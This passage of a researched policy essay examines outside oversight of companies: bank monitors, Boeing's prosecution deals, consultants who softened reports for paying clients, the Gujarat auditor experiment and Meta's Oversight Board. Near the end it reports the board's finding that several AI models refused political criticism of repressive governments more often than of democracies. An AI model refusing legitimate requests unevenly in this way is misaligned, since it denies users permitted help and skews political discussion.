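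The Federal Reserve had also announced in 2018 that the bank would replace four directors that year. Gallo and colleagues found that companies required to change their boards later had fewer violations, so the new directors may deserve some of the credit.

Outside review still mattered because the Federal Reserve needed a way to tell whether the bank had carried out its reforms or only written them down. The Federal Reserve checked the reviewer's work and made its own assessment, and Wells Fargo (2025) emphasized that the outside review was in addition to the regulator's. When the Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap in June 2025, the rest of the 2018 order stayed in force. The bank then had to show that the improvements were effective, which required a second outside review. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order in March 2026.

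The claim that the cap caused Wells Fargo to change is therefore about half right. The most important difference from HSBC may have been that the cap had no end date. Like HSBC, Wells Fargo had not finished after five years, in early 2023, and it could have stopped there if its order had expired. The reviewers could not have kept up the pressure for that long by themselves. But under a cap with no serious review, the bank's best strategy would have been to produce convincing paperwork as fast as possible.

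Passing the review also didn't mean the whole bank was well run. In September 2024, another federal regulator found the bank's safeguards against money laundering too weak and restricted its expansion into risky businesses. Removing the cap is evidence that the bank's management systems improved, but it isn't much evidence about how many customers the bank mistreats.

TD Bank may help answer the question, though one company can't settle it. TD has both a monitor, which prosecutors required in 2024, and a cap of about $434 billion on the assets of its American banks, which a regulator can lower if TD falls behind. If TD reforms faster than HSBC did, the combination of monitor and cap will be part of the reason.

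### Boeing reports on itself

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement over a charge that it had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Prosecutors let Boeing report on its own progress instead of requiring an independent monitor, because they thought the misconduct was not widespread, senior managers had not taken part, and Boeing had already improved its compliance program.

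On January 5, 2024, two days before the term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. That May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud.

A monitor might not have prevented the blowout, because the job would probably have been to check whether Boeing was honest with regulators. A lawyer doing that might never have watched anyone install a panel. Congress had also ordered outside experts to review Boeing's safety culture, and in February 2024 they reported a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the workforce. A monitor would more plausibly have caught the weak compliance program, and could have told prosecutors about it while the agreement still had years to run. Prosecutors received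 reports from Boeing itself, but did not find a breach until after the accident.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years. Federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because it made diversity a factor in choosing the monitor and partly because it gave the court too little say in the monitorship. The Justice Department, by then under new leaders, reached another agreement with Boeing in May 2025 that did not require a guilty plea. Boeing agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including $445 million for the victims' families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality, and to hire a compliance consultant of its own choice instead of a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, writing that he disagreed with the settlement but had no power to stop it. As in HSBC's case, the judge wanted closer supervision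 but could not require it.

The FAA had stronger leverage. After the blowout, it limited Boeing to 38 of the planes a month, and it raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025, after inspecting the production lines. Like the cap at Wells Fargo, the limit made it expensive for the company to fix its problems slowly. It also applied to the factory, where the bolts had been left out, rather than to the legal department.

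### The Justice Department keeps changing its mind

Boeing's terms depended partly on who ran the Justice Department. The department issued its first general principles on monitors, in Morford's 2008 memo, after a controversy over a New Jersey prosecutor who had steered a monitorship worth tens of millions of dollars to his former boss, John Ashcroft. Morford asked prosecutors to weigh the benefits of a monitor against the cost. In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, told them to favor a monitor only where there was a clear need and the benefit justified the burden. That was the policy when Boeing signed its first agreement. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, withdrew any suggestion that prosecutors should disfavor monitors. Galeotti's memo of May 2025 narrowed the use of monitors again.

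Practice has not always followed the memos. According to Mondaq's figures, the Fraud Section had no new monitorships in 2023 or 2024, while Monaco's policy was in effect. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 83 corporate settlements and declinations across the department in 2023 and 104 in 2024, so there was no shortage of cases. Companies had reason to expect they could avoid a monitor even before the official attitude changed.

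Galeotti argues that monitors "impose significant expense, stray from their core mission, and unduly interfere with business", in a statement quoted by Anti-Corruption Report's *Assessing the Criminal Division’s 2025 Take on Compliance Monitors*. The complaint about expense is fair. If the 300 people on HSBC's monitoring team had worked full time at an average of $300 an hour, they would have cost about $180 million a year. A whistleblower inside HSBC complained in 2016 of the "appalling amount of time and money spent to achieve so little", though mainly about the bank's own efforts to fix its problems. Monitors paid by the hour also have little reason to finish early, and a company under investigation is poorly placed to dispute the bill.

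The complaint about scope is harder to judge. A monitor who examines everything may waste money and distract managers from the original problem. HSBC already answered to at least 400 government and financial regulators, so it could reasonably doubt that one more would help. But those regulators had not stopped the cartels from moving money through the bank, and at BP and PG&E the next disaster came from a part of the business that the outsiders' original mandates did not cover.

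Some of the 2025 changes address these complaints without weakening the monitor much. Morgan Lewis's *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) highlights limits on costs and budgets, and regular meetings between the company, the monitor and prosecutors. A company that thinks its monitor is overspending can now say so at those meetings, so it has less need to ask the department to remove the monitor.

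### What have companies done since losing their monitors early?

The department also began ending existing monitorships early. *DOJ cuts short oversight of energy behemoth Glencore in bribery case* (Northey, 2025) reported that the department used its "sole discretion" to release Glencore, the commodities company, in March 2025. Glencore had admitted bribing foreign officials and manipulating oil prices. Its two monitors, both partners at large law firms, originally had three-year terms. Global Relay's *DOJ ends energy giant Glencore’s monitorship early* quotes the company's statement that it had "made significant progress over the last two years". That may be true, but the monitors' own assessment isn't public.

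Other companies then had a chance to argue for the same treatment. Senior officials met separately with companies and their monitors that spring, told some monitors to stop work, and questioned them about their efforts and budgets, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the British bank NatWest were among the companies with monitors at the time. In May the Criminal Division said it would review all its existing corporate agreements to see whether any should end early (Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Criminal Division Announces White Collar Enforcement Plan*).

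Hearing both sides was sensible, and some monitorships may well have become unnecessary. But a company hoping for early release has less reason to begin a slow, expensive reform, and its monitor may hesitate to press for one while officials are questioning the budget. A better rule would make early release depend on the company passing tests, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo.

There is almost no public evidence yet about how the released companies have behaved. Glencore's first 21 months without a monitor are too short a period to judge by, because the leaks about HSBC appeared almost three years after Cherkasky left, and the FCA's fine came after four years.

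## Can a reviewer stay independent when the company pays?

A company that chooses, pays and can drop its reviewer tends to get a more favorable report than the facts support. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India, where auditors stopped most of their false reporting once the factories they inspected no longer hired or paid them. In New York, consultants' emails show that they softened a report for the bank that employed them. But payment doesn't explain every failure. Two well-known American reviews, of home foreclosures and of Facebook's privacy controls, went wrong largely because regulators had designed them badly.

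### How payment influences a report

The company's influence begins when it chooses a reviewer. It can ask other companies what a reviewer is like to work with, and it has little reason to hire one known for harsh reports. Reviewers know this, so they have a reason to be lenient even if no client asks them to be.

The company reads drafts during the review, which lets it catch factual mistakes but also object to the wording. It usually knows far more about its business than the reviewer does, so the reviewer can't always tell whether a correction is honest or just convenient for the company. After the review, the company decides whether to hire the reviewer again.

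A reviewer who cared only about money would soften a report whenever

r × V > p × L

Here r is how much a softer report raises the chance of more work, V is the profit from that work, p is the chance that somebody discovers the softening, and L is what the discovery would cost the reviewer. Suppose r is 30 percentage points and V is $20 million. Softening the report then gains the reviewer $6 million on average. If p is 5%, L has to exceed $120 million to deter the reviewer. Most reviewers also want to do honest work, but they can soften a report one phrase at a time without any single change feeling dishonest.

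### What consultants changed for banks

Between 2013 and 2015, New York's banking regulator, NYDFS, took action against three consulting firms over work that banks had paid for and regulators had relied on.

The regulator found that Deloitte, while working for Standard Chartered in 2004 and 2005, had dropped a recommendation about money laundering controls from its final report, mainly because the bank objected. Deloitte had also shared other banks' confidential information with Standard Chartered, according to Associated Press' *NY regulators fault Deloitte’s bank consulting* (2013), though investigators found no evidence that it had helped the bank launder money. Deloitte paid $10 million and gave up consulting for state-regulated banks for a year. It also had to record every recommendation that a bank failed to adopt and meet the regulator monthly, according to Better Markets' *Deloitte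 Pays New York $10 Million Penalty, Halts Service* (2013).

PwC reviewed payments that the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, a Japanese bank, made for customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under US sanctions. The bank had told its staff to strip revealing details from payment messages. WealthBriefing reported that PwC, under pressure from the bank, replaced those instructions in its report with a vague reference that had no "regulatory significance". In emails, a PwC director had repeatedly put the client's satisfaction first, and nobody at the firm objected. PwC paid $25 million in 2014 and accepted a two-year ban on some kinds of work, but Gandel (2014), in *PwC fined for protecting bank that it monitored*, noted that it would still do plenty of work helping banks comply with regulators.

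The fullest account is NYDFS's *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015). In 2010, Standard Chartered's lawyers hired Promontory, a consulting firm that advertised its independence, to find past payments that might have broken US sanctions. Regulators relied partly on its reports when they settled with the bank in 2012. The table compares some of what Promontory had found or drafted with what it submitted.

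| What Promontory had found or drafted | What it submitted |
|---|---|
| The review would determine whether the bank had handled Iranian payments in a way that might hide information | The review would determine whether the bank had treated Iranian payments differently |
| Some transactions "should be called to the attention of authorities" | They "may be of interest to the authorities" |
| The names of certain branches, with the number and value of their dollar payments | No names or figures for those branches |
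| Potential violations falling over time in Jersey but rising in Dubai | A timeline for Jersey but none for Dubai |

The missing Dubai timeline matters most because potential violations there had risen more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004. One analyst had predicted "strong pushback" from the bank against such "painful information". According to another email, the most important thing was to finish the project without damaging the relationship with Standard Chartered. When investigators later asked about a request for a more "sterile" table title, a managing director testified that he had understood the word to mean "factually accurate".

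Promontory disputed the findings and accused the regulator of "regulatory overreach" (Zagaris, 2016). It had a reasonable defense of at least one change. The bank's lawyers had asked it to stop writing "violations", arguing that the word was too close to a legal term and that consultants shouldn't make legal judgments. But this doesn't explain why Promontory showed the good trend and left out the bad one.

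Two weeks after the regulator published its findings, Promontory agreed to pay $15 million and to go six months without new work that required confidential information from the regulator (Orrick's *Financial Consulting Firm Agrees to Pay $15 Million to Resolve NYDFS Investigation* (2015)). Promontory had earned $54.5 million from the project and $12.4 million from other work for Standard Chartered, so the payment was less than a quarter of its revenue from that client. Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi paid a further $315 million for putting pressure on PwC (DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014)), more than 12 times what PwC paid for giving in. Penalizing the bank that heavily probably does more to protect the next reviewer than penalizing the consultant, since the pressure came from the bank.

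These cases show how softening happens but not how often, because regulators investigate when they already suspect something, and consultants who stood up to their clients gave them no reason for suspicion.

### The foreclosure review

In 2011 and 2012, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered 16 mortgage servicers to each hire a consultant to review their foreclosures from 2009 and 2010. Mortgage servicers collect payments on home loans and carry out foreclosures, and some of the 16 had signed foreclosure documents improperly. Each consultant was to identify the borrowers the servicer had harmed and recommend compensation. The regulators called this the Independent Foreclosure Review.

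The regulators initially allowed 120 days for the reviews. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing *Outsourcing Accountability?* (2013), the chairman, Sherrod Brown, said two of the consulting firms had first expected to earn $5 million to $8 million. The firms together received more than $2 billion and reviewed about 100,000 files. That is around $20,000 a file, although some of the money went on files they never finished.

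After about 20 months, no borrower had received a check from the review. In 2013 the regulators ended it for 15 of the 16 servicers. Those servicers instead agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and provide $6 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms. *Foreclosure Review* (2014), by GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress, found that most eligible borrowers had received between $300 and $125,000 by the end of 2013. The servicers sorted borrowers into categories by features of their loans, and most borrowers never learned whether a consultant would have found an error in their case.

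PwC told the hearing that it had earned about $190 million from U.S. Bank, $175 million from Citibank and $60 million from SunTrust. According to GAO, U.S. Bank's share of the cash for borrowers, the people the review was for, was $80 million, less than half of what the bank paid PwC.

It is less clear whether the consultants favored the banks. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports of error rates ranging from 0.6% at JPMorgan Chase to 11% at Wells Fargo. The gap might reflect differences between the banks, the consultants, or the files they reviewed first, because nobody had finished a random sample. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013), an earlier report, attributed the review's problems to the complexity of the task, overly broad guidance from regulators and weak checks on consistency. The public evidence of cost and confusion is much stronger than the evidence of bias. The way consultants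 were paid probably did add to the cost, since a consultant who earns more as a job grows has little reason to shrink it.

The regulators had practical reasons for this arrangement. Daniel Stipano of the OCC testified that the agency would have had to triple or quadruple its staff to do the work itself, and that federal bidding rules would have delayed hiring consultants directly. The OCC did reject some consultants who would have been reviewing their own earlier work or who had argued the bank's case. But it had no written standard for independence, and Stipano said the agency would take a different approach if it had the choice again.

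### Why did PwC miss Cambridge Analytica?

Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2011 over its handling of users' privacy. The order, which became final in 2012, required an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years, and Facebook hired PwC to do the assessments.

PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for February 2015 to February 2017 and found that they were working "with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment. By then Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had already harvested personal data from as many as 87 million users. Facebook knew about this during the period PwC assessed, but it is unclear whether the company told PwC (Associated Press' *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018)).

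The assessment's method made such a failure likely. PwC based its opinion on the privacy program "set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed to Catch Cambridge*. This means Facebook described its own controls, and PwC checked whether they matched the description. A congressional staffer said in MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* that such assessments ask whether new employees attend training but not whether they follow the rules. An honest assessor could therefore confirm that Facebook had a procedure for supervising outside apps without learning that one app had passed on the data of millions of people.

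PwC had also given Google's privacy program a clean report in 2012, under a similar order. The FTC sued Google that year for getting around privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, after *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the practice. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it wrote both orders, told MLex that the agency would probably write them differently now.

In 2019, after the scandal, PwC criticized Facebook's privacy program, including its employee training (The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*). Facebook was still paying PwC, so payment alone can't explain the earlier clean report. But reporters and the FTC were now looking closely at Facebook, and another clean report would have embarrassed PwC. Facebook later hired a different assessor.

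### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) directly tested whether auditors report more honestly when the company doesn't hire them. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

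Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. That was well below the cost of taking and analyzing the samples, which suggests that some auditors made up their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest with the old one. The new system had four parts:

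- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
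- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

To score accuracy, the researchers compared each auditor's readings with the backchecks:

gap = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings

To score an auditor, the researchers averaged the gaps between the auditor's readings and the backchecks separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the readings matched the backchecks overall, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

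Under the old system, auditors mostly reported what the plants wanted. For particles in smoke, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Backchecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

The new system cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their reports on plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

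Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped.

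The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Honest reports put these plants at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time.

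The experiment can't show which part of the new system caused the effect, because every plant in the system got all the parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. But the researchers did not randomize its timing, and something else could have changed then. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who expects no checks can take a higher fee and still report whatever the plant likes, while checks are weak if the plant still decides whom to hire next year. They also warn that two years may be too short to see whether the engineers doing the backchecks would start to collude with the auditors.

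### Can reputation keep a reviewer honest?

Consulting firms reply that a biased report would put their reputation at risk. Owen Ryan of Deloitte told the Senate hearing that reputation was the firm's most important asset. This is a serious argument, because a bank gains little from a report by a firm that regulators distrust. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's corrupt market.

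But a reputation for accuracy depends on somebody checking the reviewer's work. New York's regulator learned what Promontory had changed only after a two-year investigation with access to thousands of documents and sworn testimony. Without such an investigation, a regulator sees only the final report, while the client knows how cooperative the consultant was.

Professional rules and legal liability help in a similar way. Accountants can lose their licenses, and the firms at the hearing said they follow their profession's standards on objectivity. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, but many still filed false readings. People harmed by a lenient report, such as a borrower who wrongly lost a home, usually have no contract with the reviewer and would find it hard to sue.

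The best reply came from Stipano, who said that most consultants with the skill and staff for a large review had worked for the banks before, so a ban on everyone with past ties would leave few people who understood the work. That is a good reason not to exclude these experts, but it doesn't rule out changing how they are paid. In Gujarat, the same firms reported more honestly as soon as someone else chose and paid them.

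### What if there are only a few possible clients?

Gujarat's audit system would be harder to copy in a small industry, where each client makes up more of a reviewer's work. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants, and a team with that many would lose about 7% of its work if one left, compared with 25% for a reviewer with four equal clients. The most advanced AI models are an extreme case because only a handful of companies build them, but there are also few nuclear operators and aircraft makers.

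A central pool works even with few clients, as long as no single company can cut off a reviewer's pay. INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, has this arrangement. But the operators also run INPO, so the pool protects reviewers from any single operator but not from all of them acting together. A pool run by a regulator would be safer.

Random assignment is less useful when there are only three or four qualified reviewers, since each will soon be assigned to the same company again. Frequent reassignment also wastes what reviewers have learned, because understanding a complicated company may take months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning the client's business is expensive. A single long term, with no renewal and no other work for the company for some years afterward, would remove most of a reviewer's reason to please the company.

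Backchecks would be the hardest part to copy. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but no comparable measurement shows whether managers listen to bad news or whether a company has underestimated the risk of a rare disaster. An accuracy bonus would also be hard to copy, because it could take decades to learn whether a reviewer's warning was right.

Some of a safety reviewer's work can be checked, though. A second team can repeat a sample of equipment tests or interviews without seeing the first team's results. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme in which the authority secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. For example, a regulator could plant a false entry in a maintenance log. This would test whether reviewers look carefully and report what they find, but not whether they judge the larger risks well.

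## What have advisory councils and oversight boards changed at technology companies?

Outside councils and boards have persuaded technology companies to reverse decisions about particular posts, explain their rules better and, in one case, keep face recognition out of police cameras for about six years. None of them could stop a chief executive determined to change direction. Meta's Oversight Board has more money and stronger powers than the others, but its decisions bind the company only in the cases it reviews.

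### How does Meta's Oversight Board work?

Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when public trust in the company was very low. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* links the decision to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which PwC's privacy assessment had missed, and to anger over Facebook's role in the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election. The board therefore followed a crisis, but it did not select its first cases until October 2020, according to its own *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

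The Oversight Board had 20 members in July (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta does not allow its employees, their spouses or its former employees to join, and it cannot fire a member. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more.

Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can take their case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board chooses which cases to hear, asks Meta questions, and decides whether the company followed its own rules, its stated values and its human rights commitments. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on the post. It can reject the recommendations that usually accompany a ruling, but must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

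Even the word "binding" needs some care. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, points out that the decisions "technically bind no one", because the board has no legal authority and exists at the whim of the company that created it. What makes a decision binding is Meta's public promise to obey it. Meta has kept that promise so far, according to the Oversight Board's *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*

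Meta has promised to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can reject the board's recommendations. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

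### How many disputes does it settle?

The Oversight Board decides very few of the disputes it receives. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), people submitted 558,227 appeals in 2024 and Meta referred eight cases, a total one-third higher than the year before. The board issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 submissions. A single decision can cover several posts, but the board can still directly correct only a tiny fraction of Meta's mistakes.

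Of those 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta reverses its original decision after learning that the board has selected a case. So in nearly half the cases, Meta seems to have needed only a second look to see its error. This is good evidence that outside review improves decisions, but it also suggests that many similar errors remain among the appeals the board did not select.

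The board can also be slow. In a five-year review, the technology newsletter Platformer criticized the board for taking disappointingly few cases and sometimes needing most of a year to decide one. By then, a post about an election or a riot has already had its effect. The board has an expedited process for urgent cases but used it only twice in 2024.

### What has Meta done with the recommendations?

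Because the board decides so few cases, its best chance of affecting ordinary users is to change Meta's rules. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. This figure includes recommendations that Meta agreed only to explore, so it doesn't show that Meta adopted the advice.

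The board keeps its own count and asks Meta for proof. In August 2025 its 317 recommendations stood as follows:

| The board's assessment | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 |
| Meta has reported progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this, or already did, but has published no proof | 47 |
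| Meta declined after studying whether it was feasible | 12 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta left it out of its answer or changed its meaning | 26 |

Meta had presumably not yet responded to the two recommendations missing from the table. The board could confirm that Meta had fully implemented 19% of its recommendations and at least partly implemented 34%. The annual report's headline figure is 74% because it also counts work in progress and work that Meta says it already does.

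The true figure for changed practice is probably somewhat above 34%, since Meta may have changed software or staff training without publishing the evidence. The number of recommendations the board has confirmed as carried out has risen from a year earlier, when it was 45 fully and 30 partly. But the number that Meta ignored or reframed also rose, from 16 to 26.

The board sets a test for success in advance for some recommendations, and Meta has declared several of these recommendations finished without meeting the test. When Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow how posts spread, the board asked it to give former users access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. To meet the test, Meta had to share a list of former users and evidence that at least 75% of them had received access in time. In an appendix to its report on late 2025, Meta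 refused to share the list, described improvements to its application process, and marked the recommendation "Complete".

The board also asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could do their work with the new tool. Meta reported no such survey, cited its "continuous engagements" with users, and closed that recommendation too. Meta did describe both recommendations as only partly implemented, and a list of former users raises a privacy question. But someone who read only the status column would think the researchers had got what the board wanted for them.

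The same appendix shows how much a law can add to a recommendation. In 2021 the board asked Facebook to publish the number of accounts it restricts, with reasons, by region and country. Meta now points to the detailed figures it publishes for the European Union, where a regulator can fine it under the Digital Services Act for leaving them out.

### Have users benefited?

At the board's suggestion, Meta began letting users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short lesson about the rule. Over three months in early 2025, more than 7.8 million Facebook and Instagram users opened the notice, almost 3 million started the lesson, and over 80% of those finished it. Meta also began responding faster to the charities and researchers who report dangerous posts. It resolved 81% of their cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier, while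 receiving four times as much material.

Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) credits the board with improving notices to users whose posts Meta removes after a government complaint. The share of those users who received a notice rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

These are signs of changed practice, but nearly all of the numbers come from Meta. Meta says it bases its assessments of the board's impact mainly on internal data, and Platformer has reported that Meta is not always forthcoming when the board asks for more data.

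The board's staff did measure one effect. Meta used to remove most posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", for anyone on its list of dangerous people, and the word led to more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule, the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose 19.5%. The staff used Meta's public research tool, so other researchers could repeat the work. But they compared the months before and after the change, and there was a war in Gaza and Lebanon during that time, so people may have had more reason to write about the dead.

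The board depends on Meta for information, and this led to a public dispute in 2021. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that a Facebook program called cross-check gave millions of prominent users extra protection from ordinary enforcement. The board then complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the program, including during the board's review of Donald Trump's suspension. HSBC's monitor reportedly had a similar problem with the bank's internal investigations. Facebook did later ask the board for a full review of cross-check, which the board published in 2022.

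### The Trump suspension

The Trump case was the biggest test of whether the board could make important decisions. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely on January 7, 2021, the day after rioters attacked the US Capitol, and asked the board to review the decision. The board asked Facebook 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven, including some about whether its design had amplified Trump's posts, and only partly answered two others.

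On May 5 the board agreed that Trump had broken Facebook's rules by praising the rioters, but found that those rules did not allow an "indefinite" suspension. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Platformer said the board had "punted" the decision back to Facebook, and CJR published an article titled *Did the Facebook Oversight Board drop the ball on Trump?* (2021).

The board had good reason to leave the penalty to Facebook. If it had chosen one itself, it would have been inventing a rule for Facebook, and the company could have avoided writing its own. The criticism is still understandable, since Facebook had created the board so that its executives would not have to make such decisions alone. In June 2021 the company set the suspension at two years and published a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest, so it had to give its reasons and a date, which it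 had not done in January.

It is unclear how long this lasted. Meta let Trump return in early 2023 but threatened tougher penalties for new violations. It dropped that threat in July 2024, during his presidential campaign. In January 2025, days after he returned to office, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension, although the board had found the original decision to suspend him justified.

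### The January 2025 policy changes

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its US fact-checking program. Meta also dropped several rules against hateful speech. Users could now call gay people mentally ill and refer to women as "household objects or property", according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta's automated systems stopped scanning for less severe violations and focused on more severe ones, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud.

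Zuckerberg had once said that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reported that critics now wondered what the board was for. In April, the board complained that Meta had announced its policy changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*.

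The board responded by ordering Meta to remove three posts that had supported anti-immigrant riots in Britain, and Meta had to comply. On the overhaul itself, the board could only make recommendations, and it made 17. Among other things, it asked Meta to find out how the new rules might harm gay and transgender people, reduce the risks, and report on its progress every six months. It also asked Meta to delete the word "transgenderism" from its policy.

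Meta formally responded to both in June 2025, saying that it was assessing their feasibility. More than 13 months later, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, as updated on August 7, 2026, still listed them as under assessment. A study of harm might take that long to assess, but deleting one word probably shouldn't, so this looks like a refusal that Meta has not wanted to announce. Both recommendations also seem to count toward the 80% that Meta says it is implementing or exploring.

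In November 2025, Meta asked its Oversight Board how to introduce Community Notes outside the United States. The system lets users add context to misleading posts. The board advised caution, including delays where Meta's safeguards were not ready, and in June 2026 Meta agreed to follow part of the advice. The board's work was useful and may prevent harm in some countries, but Meta had already chosen the system and asked only where and how fast to introduce it.

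### Where does the board stand in late 2026?

Platformer reported on April 2, 2026, that Meta had told members of its Oversight Board it might stop funding the board after 2028, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026). Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* added that Meta had already cut the board's 2026 budget significantly, planned further cuts, and was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

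In May, Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had paid for the board's work through 2028. He presented this as a renewed commitment, but it does not contradict the April report, which was about what happens after 2028. Meta paid $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the previous commitment, made in 2024, was at least $30 million a year for three years. If so, one more year at the old rate would have cost more than twice as much.

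The trust has therefore worked about as well as its design allowed. It let the board criticize Meta harshly in 2025 without immediately losing its funding, but it could not stop Meta from gradually losing interest in the board.

The board has meanwhile looked for new subjects. In June 2026 it raised due process concerns in its first review of how Meta bans accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In July it published research on AI models made by Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The models refused to generate political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The four companies other than Meta have not promised to answer the board. The board would like to work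 with AI companies formally, but Tolomia reports that this would require changes to its legal documents and that Meta had not acted on them.

In October 2026 the board's co-chairs complained about two election mistakes by Meta. The company had removed an Instagram account belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement shortly before the US midterm elections, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, while he was running for reelection. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

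The Oversight Board (2026) said that cross-check should have protected the No Kings accounts. It also said that Meta still had no public measure of how well it enforces its rules during elections, which the board had requested after Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The board could order Meta to restore a post, but by Brazil's 2026 election it still could not find out how often Meta removed posts by mistake.

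### Five smaller bodies

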